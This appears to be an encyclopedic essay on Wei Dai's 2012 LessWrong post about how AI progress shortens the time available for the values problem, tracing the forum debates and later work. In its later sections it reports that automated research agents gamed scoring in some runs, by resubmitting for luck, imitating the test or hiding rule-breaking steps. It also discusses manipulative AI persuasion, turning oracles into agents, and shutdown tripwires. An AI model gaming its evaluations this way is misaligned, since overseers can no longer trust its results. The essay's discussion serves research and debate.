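# Wei Dai's "Reframing the Problem of AI Progress" (2012)

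## The post and the debate it entered

*Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* is a two-paragraph post that Wei Dai published on the online forum LessWrong on 12 April 2012. Dai argues that the real problem with advanced AI is how to build, or become, a superintelligence that shares our values. (A superintelligence is any entity much more intelligent than present humans, such as a program, an enhanced person or an organised group of minds.) This problem looks very difficult, so time to work on it is valuable. Dai therefore objects only to AI progress that shortens this time and "doesn't contribute to the solution". Such research does harm, even if it looks innocent by itself.

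Outside LessWrong, people know Dai mostly for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that the Bitcoin white paper cites. On LessWrong, he worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and originated updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have picked before making any observations. He had also written a 2011 post about how to steer the arrival of superintelligence, and he still stood by it in 2012.

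### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong is a forum about how people reason badly and how they might reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009, and many of its regulars came to share his worries about intelligent machines. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AI company Novamente, told Luke Muehlhauser that the typical LessWrong participant was already very rational and might do better to practise empathy. Muehlhauser agreed that this was true of many participants.

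Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. One LessWrong commenter put its 2010 budget at about $500,000. The Singularity here means the transition, by whatever route, to a world shaped by greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky had once wanted to bring it about as quickly as possible, which helps to explain the organisation's original name, the Singularity Institute *for* Artificial Intelligence. He later reversed his position completely. In 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky described its mission that October in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2014) published. He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, so the Institute would have to do it.

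Muehlhauser restated much of the Institute's standard warning in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange of messages with Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The Institute warned that engineers would some day build an AI that could improve its own design or produce a better successor. The better system would also be better at making improvements, so machine intelligence would rise rapidly in an intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and very few possible goals would leave room for people. Muehlhauser told Hibbard that billions of possible goal systems lead to human extinction. He compared getting the first superintelligent AI to learn human values and act on them to getting the very first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

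The forum used "Friendly AI" for a superintelligent AI that reliably acts on human values, and "unfriendly AI", or UFAI, for one that does not share them. A UFAI could take the atoms people are made of because it wants raw materials, even if it is indifferent to people rather than hostile. Hibbard found this too pessimistic. He argued that people who live close to one another learn each other's values well, and that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to do the same. Muehlhauser answered that being able to learn human values does not give a machine any motive to serve them.

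Self-improving software is one route to superintelligence. Another is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain as software. The copy might run faster than the original, and its owner (or the copy itself) could duplicate it at will. Much of the argument that led to Dai's post depended on whether uploads count as AI.

### The complaint about a single disaster

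In the preceding post, *against “AI risk”*, Dai had asked why the Institute and the forum dwelt so much on "AI-FOOM disaster", foom being slang for an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to stop. They seemed to have much less concern for five other things:

- a disaster from biotechnology or nanotechnology;
- a Malthusian world of uploads, in which emulated minds multiply until each has barely enough to live on;
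- a highly destructive war;
- bad ideas or philosophies that spread among humans or their successors and override their values;
- an upload "singleton", a single power in control of everything, that hardens into something worse than the best kind of superintelligence our universe could support.

The last of these could happen without anyone dying. The future would just be worse than it could have been, and Dai already lists that as a failure alongside war and plague.

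Dai also objected to the title of Muehlhauser's series of posts on strategy, "AI Risk and Opportunity", and suggested "The Singularity, Risks and Opportunities" instead. Dai thought it strange to assume, before the analysis had begun, that both the dangers and the remedies must involve AI. Dai added that the community sometimes came across as a doomsday cult, and that it would help not to concentrate on one particular doom.

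Carl Shulman, who had spent time researching most of these dangers, wrote the main reply and accepted little of this. He thought most of the list already counted as AI risk. Brain emulations are artificial intelligence by standard definitions, he argued, so the categor​y includes both the crowded world of uploads and the ossified singleton, and it can reasonably include the drift of values among posthumans. He also argued that people already spend vast sums fighting over politics and norms, so a few more people working against bad ideas among present-day humans would add little.

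Shulman judged biotechnology a smaller existential risk than AI, meaning that it was less likely to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He also called it "nowhere near as neglected", since governments and Bill Gates were paying attention to it. He had spent between 50 and 300 hours on nanotechnology and had seen diminishing returns. Experts on nuclear winter had told him that even a global nuclear exchange would be very unlikely to cause human extinction, and he thought survivors would very probably regain any lost technology. Another commenter doubted they would, because a second industrial revolution would have to do without the easily reached coal and oil, which are gone.

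Shulman made the stronger case about where to put effort, because he gave reasons for his ranking of the dangers and Dai offered no competing estimates. Dai did make the more limited point that the items affect one another, since a Friendly AI would prevent war as surely as it would prevent an unfriendly AI, and opportunities outside AI affect the danger from AI. That is a reason to begin an analysis with a wide view, but it does not show that any of the five deserved more money or attention than AI was getting.

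Dai had the stronger argument about the phrase "AI risk". Shulman's defence relied on a broad definition of AI, while Dai's complaint concerned what people have in mind when they say or hear the phrase. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky had imagined someone wanting to scan and upgrade human brains "before any AI is developed", which plainly excludes uploads from AI. Shulman suggested that this narrower usage was insiders' jargon. Dai replied that the book was presumably for a general audience, and that its only chapter on AI mentioned none of the three scenarios Shulman wanted to count as AI risk. He asked whether a newcomer reading the Institute's public materials would conclude that it cared about a fairly narrow range of scenarios, and the reply was "Yes."

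Nobody found a better phrase, though. Dai proposed "Singularity-related risks and opportunities", but Shulman thought "Singularity" brought to mind the sudden explosion even more strongly than "AI" did. Someone else suggested "Threats and Opportunities Associated With Profound Sociotechnological Change". Dai admitted he had no further suggestions.

### What is wrong with the word "risk"

At 9:18 UTC on 12 April, Dai commented in the same thread with another reason for disliking the phrase "AI risk". The earlier complaint was that the phrase leaves too much out. Dai now argued that it misleads people even about unfriendly AI, the one danger it undoubtedly covers. Ten hours later, Dai published an expanded version of the comment as a separate post, *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*.

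The central sentence is nearly the same in the comment and the post. The comment ends with a note that the argument "includes AI progress that is not immediately dangerous". Dai cut those words from the post and opened it with a quotation that makes the same point as a joke. He also added a second paragraph that sets aside several familiar disputes, including whether an intelligence explosion is possible, and lists what a critic would have to show instead. That paragraph rests on the idea that humanity could survive and still lose most of what the future might have held.

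The quotation comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and author of *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends the idea that highly intelligent agents can have almost any goal. Armstrong is paraphrasing a typical AI researcher who has just heard the warning. The researcher finds the subject fascinating and says that Armstrong should look into it and that the government should give him more money. But the researcher adds that, fortunately, "my own research has no chance of producing a super intelligent AGI", and so will carry on as before.

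The researcher may be right that their own project won't produce a superintelligence, since hardly any project in 2012 had a chance of doing so. But if everyone in the field reasons this way, the field still advances, leaving less time to solve the values problem, even though no individual has done anything that felt dangerous.

Dai partly blames the word "risk", which suggests a small chance of something bad happening suddenly and invites comparison with physics catastrophes and astronomical disasters. Under *against “AI risk”*, one commenter brought up the old question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and another imagined NASA announcing a 20 per cent chance of an asteroid strike. Physicists can check whether a particular nuclear test could set off the disaster, and go ahead once they have ruled it out. An AI researcher who follows that model asks whether the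 program they are working on this year could destroy the world. It could not, so the matter seems closed. Dai thinks this is the wrong question, because "slow steady progress towards losing the future is just as worrisome" as a sudden catastrophe.

This is plausible as a remark about connotation, and Dai claims no more than that. The technical meaning of "existential risk" was already broader. Another commenter in the thread cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers anything from which Earth-originating intelligent life would never recover. A slow decline could meet that definition as easily as an explosion.

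It is harder to say whether the word really kept researchers working on AI. Armstrong's line is a caricature, and Dai gives no source for it. Some developers carried on for a simpler reason. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who followed the Institute's work, told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the issue at all. In Tallinn's view, recorded in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the Institute's most important contribution was pointing out the problem in the first place. A better phrase would not help with people who had never heard the argument. The caricature also doesn't fit Goertzel, who agreed with Muehlhauser that AGI was a potential existential risk and was openly trying to build it. It fits people who know the warning, grant that it is interesting, and think it applies to somebody else's work. There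 were surely many such people, but nobody in the thread had counted them.

### How readers took it

The post did reasonably well by the forum's standards. A later listing shows it with 32 points from readers' votes, compared with 11 for the comment it grew out of. Much of the discussion was not about the wording but about what a researcher who accepted the argument should do, and whether anyone could slow AI down. When Dai suggested persuading promising researchers to choose other careers, one reader remarked that the organisation's real name must be the Singularity Institute *against* Artificial Intelligence. Another reader came closer to what Dai had written by proposing a longer name, under which the Institute would be for or against AI depending on which looked wiser "Upon Due Consideration".

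A less friendly commenter revived the charge of cultism and argued that, if the danger were real, it was incredibly unlikely that the best account of it would come from someone whose first notable achievement was a popular blog. Such reactions were common at the time. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, most people used to respond to the topic by asking to hear about it again when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced concern, the objection became that no real experts in AI agreed.

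On 13 April, the day after Dai's post, Muehlhauser, at the Institute, told Hibbard in nearly Dai's words that work on AGI capabilities "merely brings forward the date by which we must solve these Very Hard Problems". The version of their dialogue that they published that July links to the post. Muehlhauser had already asked Hibbard on 8 April about speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research, so the policy did not originate with Dai. Dai's contribution was to base the case for delay solely on the difficulty of the values problem, which let readers accept it without first believing in an intelligence explosion or near-certain extinction.

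The Institute could use a clearer statement of its case. In May, Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique of it, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, granted that the complaints were either correct or ones that the Institute had not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". A comment under the critique linked to Dai's post, and other threads linked to it until September 2013. By then the Institute had its new name, and a commenter who was trying out framings in public talks admitted under Dai's post that a new way of presenting AI risk had been on a to-do list for several months. The phrase "AI risk" survived, and Slate Star Codex still used it in the title of its survey of researchers' opinions.

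## How harmless-looking research could do harm

Dai argues for delay because somebody has to solve the values problem before the first superintelligence arrives, or we may be stuck with whatever does arrive. Research that makes superintelligence arrive sooner without also speeding up the solution lowers the chance of solving the problem in time, even if the program it produces never hurts anyone.

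Research that produces a harmless program can still do harm through what other people learn from it. The program can demonstrate a faster search method or a better way of learning from data, and anyone who reads about it can use the idea in a more powerful program.

*Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* makes an exception for work on the solution. Dai's reasoning supports applying this exception only to projects that bring the solution forward by more than they bring superintelligence forward, though taken literally it would excuse any project that contributes even slightly to the solution.

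### An example with dates

Dai gave no numbers, and the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose people expect superintelligence in 2060 and a solution to the values problem in 2065. Both forecasts are uncertain, so let the gap between the two dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years. If A is the expected arrival date, S the expected date of the solution and σ the standard deviation, the chance of being in time is

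P = Φ((A − S) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is Φ(−0.5), or about 31 per cent.

Now suppose a project brings superintelligence forward by two years and the solution forward by half a year. The expected gap grows from 5 years to 6.5, and the chance falls to about 26 per cent, so the project does harm overall even though it speeds up the solution. If it had brought the solution forward by three years instead, the gap would have shrunk to 4 years and the chance would have risen to about 34 per cent. A project that moves both dates equally leaves the chance unchanged.

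Hardly any single project brings superintelligence forward by two years. But with these dates, each year sooner lowers the chance by about 3.5 percentage points, so a project that only brings superintelligence forward by one day lowers it by about one in ten thousand. Nobody working on the project would notice, but seven hundred such projects would bring superintelligence forward by almost two years.

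The calculation also shows that Dai's argument depends on the problem being hard, but not too hard, because delay matters most when the solution is expected close to the date it is needed. If people expected the solution in 2090, the chance of having it by 2060 would be about 0.1 per cent, and an extra year would barely raise it.

The example leaves out the harm done by waiting. In the comments on *against "AI risk"*, one person pointed out that an early Singularity might save everyone now alive, while nearly all of them would die before a late one. Someone who cares mostly about present people could reasonably prefer the earlier date, even with worse odds of a good outcome.

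Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to war and engineered disease, which a Friendly AI might prevent. This risk is easier to include in the calculation. Suppose other disasters have the same chance of ruining the future each year until superintelligence arrives. In the example, that chance would have to exceed 8 per cent a year for getting superintelligence two years sooner to make up for the lower chance of solving the values problem. A commenter in the same thread similarly judged, without doing the arithmetic, that unfriendly AI is such a large share of existential risk that gains in safety easily outweigh gains in speed.

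The argument's most doubtful assumption is that safety researchers can make progress however advanced AI is. If they need capable systems to work on, the date they solve safety depends partly on when those systems arrive.

### Tools without a will of their own

Some of Dai's critics thought most AI research was safe because it produced tools, which have no goals. One of them, commenting under *against “AI risk”*, offered to build a program that, given enough computing time, would generate mathematical proofs far beyond human ability. It would share no values with its maker, but it would also do nothing in the real world. Even if the program looked for ways to break into a mainframe to finish sooner, the commenter doubted it would correctly connect its symbols to real objects, and thought it might just stop the clock that timed it.

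Dai replied that this was the same trap of thinking your work is fine as long as it doesn't immediately destroy the Earth. Somebody else could use ideas from the proof generator's design to build something that does affect the real world.

The critic was not much worried by that person, and supposed that by 2022 everyone would have powerful problem-solving tools. Someone with a bad idea might download open-source software and build a self-directed machine that was vastly superhuman by 2012 standards, but everyone else, using the same tools, would be vastly superhuman by those standards too. The argument appeared again under Dai's next post, this time with the example that a tank with a will of its own still loses to a much larger force of ordinary tanks. Someone replied by asking why the example was tanks and not automated biochemistry laboratories, since one laboratory controlled by a superior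 intelligence might defeat all the others and the rest of the biosphere too. This is a good answer, because having the same tools as an attacker only helps if defending is about as easy as attacking.

Dai's example was persuasion. A superintelligent AI could read what you have written, form a model of you, and find the arguments most likely to make you give up your goals in favour of its own. Your tools would have to defend you against this without freezing your mind, which would stop you making real moral or philosophical progress. If they could do that, Dai said, you would have pretty much solved the Friendly AI problem already, and might as well ask the tools how to build a Friendly AI.

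Another commenter suggested having the tool list equally convincing counter-arguments. Dai asked whether "equally convincing" meant that each counter-argument would exactly cancel the argument you had just read, leaving your mind unchanged. Someone else remarked that this would be disappointing when your mother emailed to cheer you up.

Commenters also noticed that a human with the same tool could do the manipulating. Dai agreed, and had already said so in brackets. He rightly thought this strengthened his case, because he had been arguing against the idea that AI progress is safe as long as the AI has no will to act. But he had also conceded that if good enough tools could explain how to build a Friendly AI, research on tools might contribute to the solution.

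Karnofsky emphasized this possibility a month later. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it for a person to consider, as Google Maps does with a route. He thought an AGI used as a tool would be far safer, and that it might also help people think through friendliness so well that all earlier work on the theory became irrelevant.

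In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky preferred to call such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions, and the danger might come from the planning. One commenter on the critique observed that following a computer's directions is probably fine when you are driving, but less clearly fine when they are a long, complicated plan for something important and you don't really understand the reason for each step.

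Dai's reply to Karnofsky was mostly about competition. A tool has to summarise its calculations for a person, who then has to read the summary, understand it and decide what to do, so the tool will be much less powerful than an equivalent agent. There may be no useful way to summarise such huge calculations, or people may not find one before somebody builds an agent. Anyone who has the tool can also easily convert it into an agent.

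A reply under *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* treated an AI tool and its user as a single system. If the user's intelligence limits that system, the same tool will be more powerful when a superhuman intelligence uses it. If it doesn't, the tool is making the decisions, and the problem of making an AI do what its operator wants remains.

It may be easy to turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts. Tallinn had described to Karnofsky a trivial program that keeps asking an oracle which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought such a loop would probably be simple to write, though it might not achieve as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. A systems administrator who commented on the critique was already doing something similar at work, first writing a program that answers a question and then, once the answers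 were reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

Turning a tool into an agent is now ordinary engineering. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the language model Claude Opus 4.8 into a researcher by running it in a loop. In each round, Claude read earlier results, searched the web, wrote a training program, sent the trained model for scoring and saved notes for the next round. Dai was right that tools soon get turned into agents. But these agents were doing safety research, which also gives some support to Karnofsky's hope.

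### Securing something that does not exist yet

A commenter on *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* doubted that anyone could solve a problem they knew virtually nothing about. The commenter argued that nobody could have designed provably secure online banking before the Internet, and that making AGI safe would likewise first require real progress towards dangerous AGI. The reply was a link to another post and an offer to say more if that didn't answer the question.

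The history of cryptography gives some support to both sides. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, long before banks had websites, so some of the foundations did come first. But Dai had stressed how often such foundations fail. In a comment that Karnofsky quotes, Dai feared that someone would prove an AI design safe, and that the proof, or the definition of safety behind it, would turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of practice. Dai expected AI to be harder, and thought researchers would not have decades to refine their methods.

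Karnofsky's conclusion that complex plans usually fail without feedback supports the commenter's view, but it also supports Dai's, because learning from feedback takes time.

Karnofsky and Tallinn had already run into this difficulty in their 2011 conversation. Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour departed from expected norms. He admitted that the exact value of such tools was hard to assess because no one knew how long it would be before they might be needed, and Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue.

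Suppose the commenter is right and, in the earlier example, safety researchers can do nothing useful until AI reaches a certain level in 2045. They then need 20 years, so they finish five years after superintelligence arrives in 2060. A breakthrough in 2012 that brings the whole sequence forward by two years leaves the gap at 5 years and the chance at 31 per cent. But a breakthrough in 2050 that brings only superintelligence forward by two years cuts the chance to 24 per cent. The timing argument therefore still holds, but the objection changes which research is harmful. Most AI research in 2012 would be harmless, and the damage would come from research that shortens the period when safety researchers can do useful work.

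Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that capable systems help. They studied ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of an automated researcher worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to fix it in a small open model. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The evaluator threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability, and a monitor rejected any that copied behaviour from a stronger model.

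For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untreated model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, automated researchers running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures.

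The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so scored higher partly by luck. It is more telling that the automated researchers did no better when they started from a human idea. They cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human.

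Nobody could have done this in 2012, when neither such models nor agents that could fix them existed. The commenter was right that capability had to come first for problems of this kind, and progress in capability has clearly led to solutions sooner.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already have tests. They contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding information a model has learned but does not reveal. On those tasks, the humans who judge an automated researcher's work can miss its mistakes. The values problem is mostly of this second kind, because there is no public test for whether a superintelligence would share our values, so the agents have no score to improve.

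Even with good tests, the agents sometimes cheated. The study detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

The same kind of loop could also improve capabilities, for which there are many tests. If automated research speeds up whatever work people can easily score, it may hasten superintelligence more than it hastens the discovery of a way to make it safe. By Dai's reasoning, the research would then do harm even if it also fixed deception and sycophancy in today's models.

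## Why survival is not the test of a good outcome

Dai warns in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* that if superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved the values problem, we may "be stuck with something very suboptimal even if it doesn't kill us". The Malthusian world of uploads and the ossified upload singleton, both listed in Dai's preceding post, would be failures of this kind. Humanity's descendants would survive in both cases, and there might be no single year in which disaster struck. Dai would still count the future as lost, because he compares it with the best one that a superintelligence sharing our values could have brought about.

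### What a critic has to show

Dai thinks three familiar debates are largely irrelevant to how serious the problem of AI progress is. The first is whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If it isn't, superintelligence will take longer to arrive but could still have the wrong values. The second is whether a superintelligence can have arbitrary goals. Even if it can't, the goals it can have may not include ours. The third is how sure we can be that a non-Friendly superintelligence would destroy human civilisation. Even if it left us the Earth, it would deprive us of most of what we could have had by keeping the rest of the universe for itself.

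According to Dai, a critic really needs to defend one of these positions:

- No superintelligence is possible, not even a modest one. In that case there is no deadline for solving the values problem.
- The future will turn out close to the best possible if everyone just pushes on with their own research. In that case delay gains almost nothing.
- We don't care very much about the far future and distant strangers. In that case we may as well pursue AI for its immediate benefits.

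A critic could also deny that the values problem is hard. Dai assumes that it is, but does not list this assumption as open to challenge. If the problem is easy, researchers will probably solve it in time even if AI progress brings the deadline closer.

One commenter called the list a "false dilemma", since someone might think that superintelligence is possible but can't arise quickly, or that people will make themselves superintelligent long before they can build AI. Dai answered that he hadn't meant the list to be complete. He also asked why a slow arrival would leave us powerless to prevent the default outcome, and said that anyone who expects humans to get there first should think about how to improve our own intelligence safely. Another reply explained that this matters because people who grow far beyond present humans don't automatically keep their values. Dai's original sentence already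 covers this case, since it refers to how to "build or become" a superintelligence.

### Is even a modest superintelligence possible?

Dai had defended the possibility earlier in 2012, in *Modest Superintelligences*. The post describes entities that could control the future and prevent existential risks and Malthusian outcomes. People could build them without relying on rapid self-improvement. Their model is John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing.

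| Level | Members | Speed of thought |
|---|---|---|
| MSI-1 | 100,000 clones with von Neumann's level of intelligence, trained from birth to work together | Human |
| MSI-2 | 10 billion emulations of von Neumann | 10 times human |
| MSI-3 | 10²⁰ emulations of von Neumann | 1,000 times human |

Dai estimated that the clones would cost about $100 billion, at $10 million each, and compared this to the cost of the Apollo programme. But $100 billion would pay for only 10,000 clones, the number Dai used in the comments. The 100,000 clones in the post would cost $1 trillion.

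A sceptic asked why the world's many educated people aren't already a superintelligence. Dai answered that they coordinate poorly and that too few people are as capable as von Neumann. He thought clones with the same upbringing would coordinate better, and guessed that the 10,000 most intelligent people alive would achieve much less than 10,000 copies of the most intelligent one. Others in the thread were willing to call existing organisations weakly superintelligent, since no individual could have built the Large Hadron Collider.

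Donald Hobson raised a statistical objection to the clones. Suppose genes account for half of the variation in intelligence and von Neumann was one in a billion, or 6 standard deviations above the mean. Someone that exceptional probably had both unusually good genes and unusual luck in everything else, and a clone inherits only the genes. If T is a person's ability and h the share of variation due to genes, then

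expected T of a clone = h × T of the original = 0.5 × 6 = 3.

About one person in 750 is at least three standard deviations above the mean in ability, which was more than nine million people in 2012. Individual clones would vary, and on the same assumptions, about 3 in 10,000 would equal or surpass the original.

Dai asked whether the estimate assumed an average upbringing, since his budget would cover the best education available. Another commenter noted that von Neumann may have come from an especially able family, which would raise the estimate. Someone else thought the usual heritability figures overstate the effect of genes, which would lower it. A more basic difficulty was that nobody could clone humans, and early attempts would probably cause many miscarriages and harm many children.

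Hobson's objection badly weakens the case for the cheapest plan, but it does little to show that superintelligence is impossible. An emulation copies the finished brain, including the effects of any luck in its development, so emulations would not regress to the mean. The impossibility claim has also become much harder to defend since 2012. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the best language models were barely coherent in 2019 and outscored PhD-level experts on difficult science questions six years later.

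### Do people care about the far future?

One commenter suggested asking the economist Robin Hanson whether people really care about the far future or are just signalling (saying so to look good). Someone replied that Hanson would probably answer "both", and that the word "just" was misleading. A person can care about something and also enjoy being seen to care.

Someone who gives no weight to people born after 2100 has little reason to mind if values slowly decay over the following millennium, but they still have reason to fear a superintelligence that arrives in their own lifetime and kills them. Indifference to the far future therefore weakens Dai's claim about slow losses much more than it weakens the older warning about a sudden disaster.

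### The argument over orthogonality

The most careful objection came from a commenter who largely agreed with Dai. This was probably Vladimir Nesov, because the comment compared Dai's post to "my complaint about the focus on intelligence explosion", and Nesov had made that complaint the previous November in a comment on Muehlhauser's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011, posted as lukeprog). Nesov had argued that an intelligence explosion is only one way to lose control of the future. People might instead alter their own minds or experiment on uploads, and human values would lose their influence "slowly but just as irrevocably".

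The 2012 commenter thought Dai's version required readers to hold two beliefs: that ethics is about optimising, so a good future isn't good enough if a better one is possible, and that the best outcomes are much better than the default. The commenter saw the likelihood of an indifferent AI as a strong argument for the second belief, and one that gave people something concrete to imagine, and so wanted to make that case first and develop the more abstract argument later. Dai agreed that his version needed both beliefs, but thought it might especially appeal to AI researchers who were drawn to the idea of optimality.

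The argument that AI would be indifferent to humans usually relied on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, published a month after Dai's post, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis, with some caveats, as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Dai thought it was too early to conclude that this was true. The word "orthogonality" also suggested that intelligence and values are fully independent, and AI researchers who doubted this might dismiss the whole warning. For people who couldn't see why the default outcome would be bad, he suggested starting with the Malthusian scenario, or with a weaker version of the thesis under another name.

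The commenter then proposed a weaker version, that most ways of building AGI probably won't give us something close to human values even if we try, and that making the system more powerful would worsen the consequences without fixing the problem. The commenter made an exception for emulations, which would be "just faster humans" with more dangerous tools. Dai recognised most of this as Yudkowsky's idea that human values are complex and fragile (they have many parts, and leaving one out could ruin the result) and recommended keeping that name. The commenter agreed that "orthogonality" was somewhat misleading.

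The new version suits Dai's argument better because Dai needs a claim about what researchers will probably build, while Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. The new claim is harder to establish, though, and neither of them offered much evidence for it in the thread. They also didn't consider systems that learn mainly from human writing, as today's language models do. Such systems may come closer to human values than the approaches they had in mind.

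### A researcher who preferred the default

At the same time, Dai was having a related argument with David Dalrymple, a 20-year-old researcher whose thesis project had some bearing on whole brain emulation. Dalrymple rejected the idea that intelligence and goals are separable. He also valued technological progress for its own sake, and thought it morally wrong to hold progress back to preserve the human status quo if a superior civilisation could replace us.

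He had thought about the Malthusian scenario of crowded worlds of uploads, and about Hanson's "burning the cosmic commons", in which colonists use up the universe's resources in a race to expand. He concluded that neither was particularly bad. He pointed out that our values are probably not close to those of people in 50,000 BC either, and that we don't regret this.

Dai asked Dalrymple whether he was really almost indifferent between a universe full of happiness and one full of beings struggling to survive, if their technology was equally advanced. Dalrymple replied that technology tends to reduce suffering, citing a comparison of Europe with Africa, and that progress is easier to define than pleasure or pain. Dai asked about hunter-gatherers and farmers, and observed that a universe with neither life nor technology would contain even less suffering. The smoothness of the universe is even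 easier to define than technology, but maximising it would be absurd.

He then asked Dalrymple to imagine two futures with the same technology but different amounts of suffering. If Dalrymple preferred the one with less, he had a reason to guide progress. This is the strongest point in the exchange because it applies even to someone who doesn't share Dai's values. Anyone with a preference about the future, however unusual, needs a reason to think unguided progress will satisfy it.

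Dalrymple's reason was that he had "the utmost faith in Nature" to make things better on average. When someone challenged this, he said he had chosen the word "faith" deliberately. Yudkowsky argued in reply that wanting future minds to be free and varied is itself a human value, and that most possible AIs would have no interest in novelty or diversity. An AI that only wanted paperclips, for example, would fill its part of the universe with them.

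### Losing ground to competitors

In 2013 Dai explained in more detail how values could gradually be lost without an intelligence explosion, in a LessWrong argument with Paul Christiano, a researcher then affiliated with MIRI. He used "value drift" to mean a change in the values of humanity as a whole, which can happen even if no individual changes their mind.

Some values are easier than others to pass on to a machine. Someone who wants to turn the universe into "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), or who only wants academic fame, may think the goal is easy to specify and put each new kind of AI to work at once. People with more complicated values will wait until they know how to make the AI respect those values. Dai expected AI to advance in spurts, with new designs that needed new safety methods, so cautious people would have to wait again each time. Since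 AIs are easy to copy, even a short delay could put them at a large disadvantage.

Suppose cautious people own half of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 12 per cent. After a century the cautious would own about 14 per cent of the total, and after two centuries less than 3 per cent. Nobody would have robbed them, and in the first century alone they would have become almost 14,000 times richer. They would still be comfortable but would have lost most of their share. Whether that means they have lost the future depends on whether one accepts the optimising view that the 2012 commenter identified.

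Dai concluded that only a singleton could prevent this. Christiano agreed that a singleton could help by blocking dangerous technology, but said the same was true of risks from biology, physics or even early explosives, and that this was far from showing that nothing else would work. He thought people could build AIs that left their owners in control, or that pursued what the owners would want if they thought for longer, without first solving the deepest problems of philosophy. Dai replied that competitors would not wait for him to finish.

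Christiano was right that Dai had not ruled out other remedies. The growth gap in the example exists only because caution slows growth and other people can choose not to be cautious. If safety methods slowed growth very little, or governments made everyone use them, most of the gap would close without a single power controlling everything.

### The debate in 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of control that could happen even if no AI tries to seize power. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but they have less influence over the result. The changes also reinforce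 one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can influence laws, and a culture made largely by AI can change what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently disempower humanity.

A critic can answer that people don't have to work to have power. Pensioners do little paid work, and politicians still court them. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on younger people, so they are weak evidence about a country that depends on nobody. A better reply is that if everyone had a faithful AI assistant early enough, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise.

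MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that everything depends on aligning AI, which will then solve our other problems. They expect some decisions to come too soon for AI to help, including who controls superintelligence, what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. To show how little time there might be, they imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. They argue that many of these decisions won't go well by default, but they don't claim that fast progress is worse overall.

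The philosopher MacAskill took this further in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), which he wrote partly with Moorhouse. He treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how well things go if we do. In one example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 per cent of the possible value. Making survival certain would add 2 percentage points to the expected total, while making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 72, which is 36 times as much. *Better Futures* argues that a near-best future is a narrow target, because a single serious moral mistake, for instance about how to treat digital minds, could lose most of the value even in a world that seemed wonderful to the people living in it.

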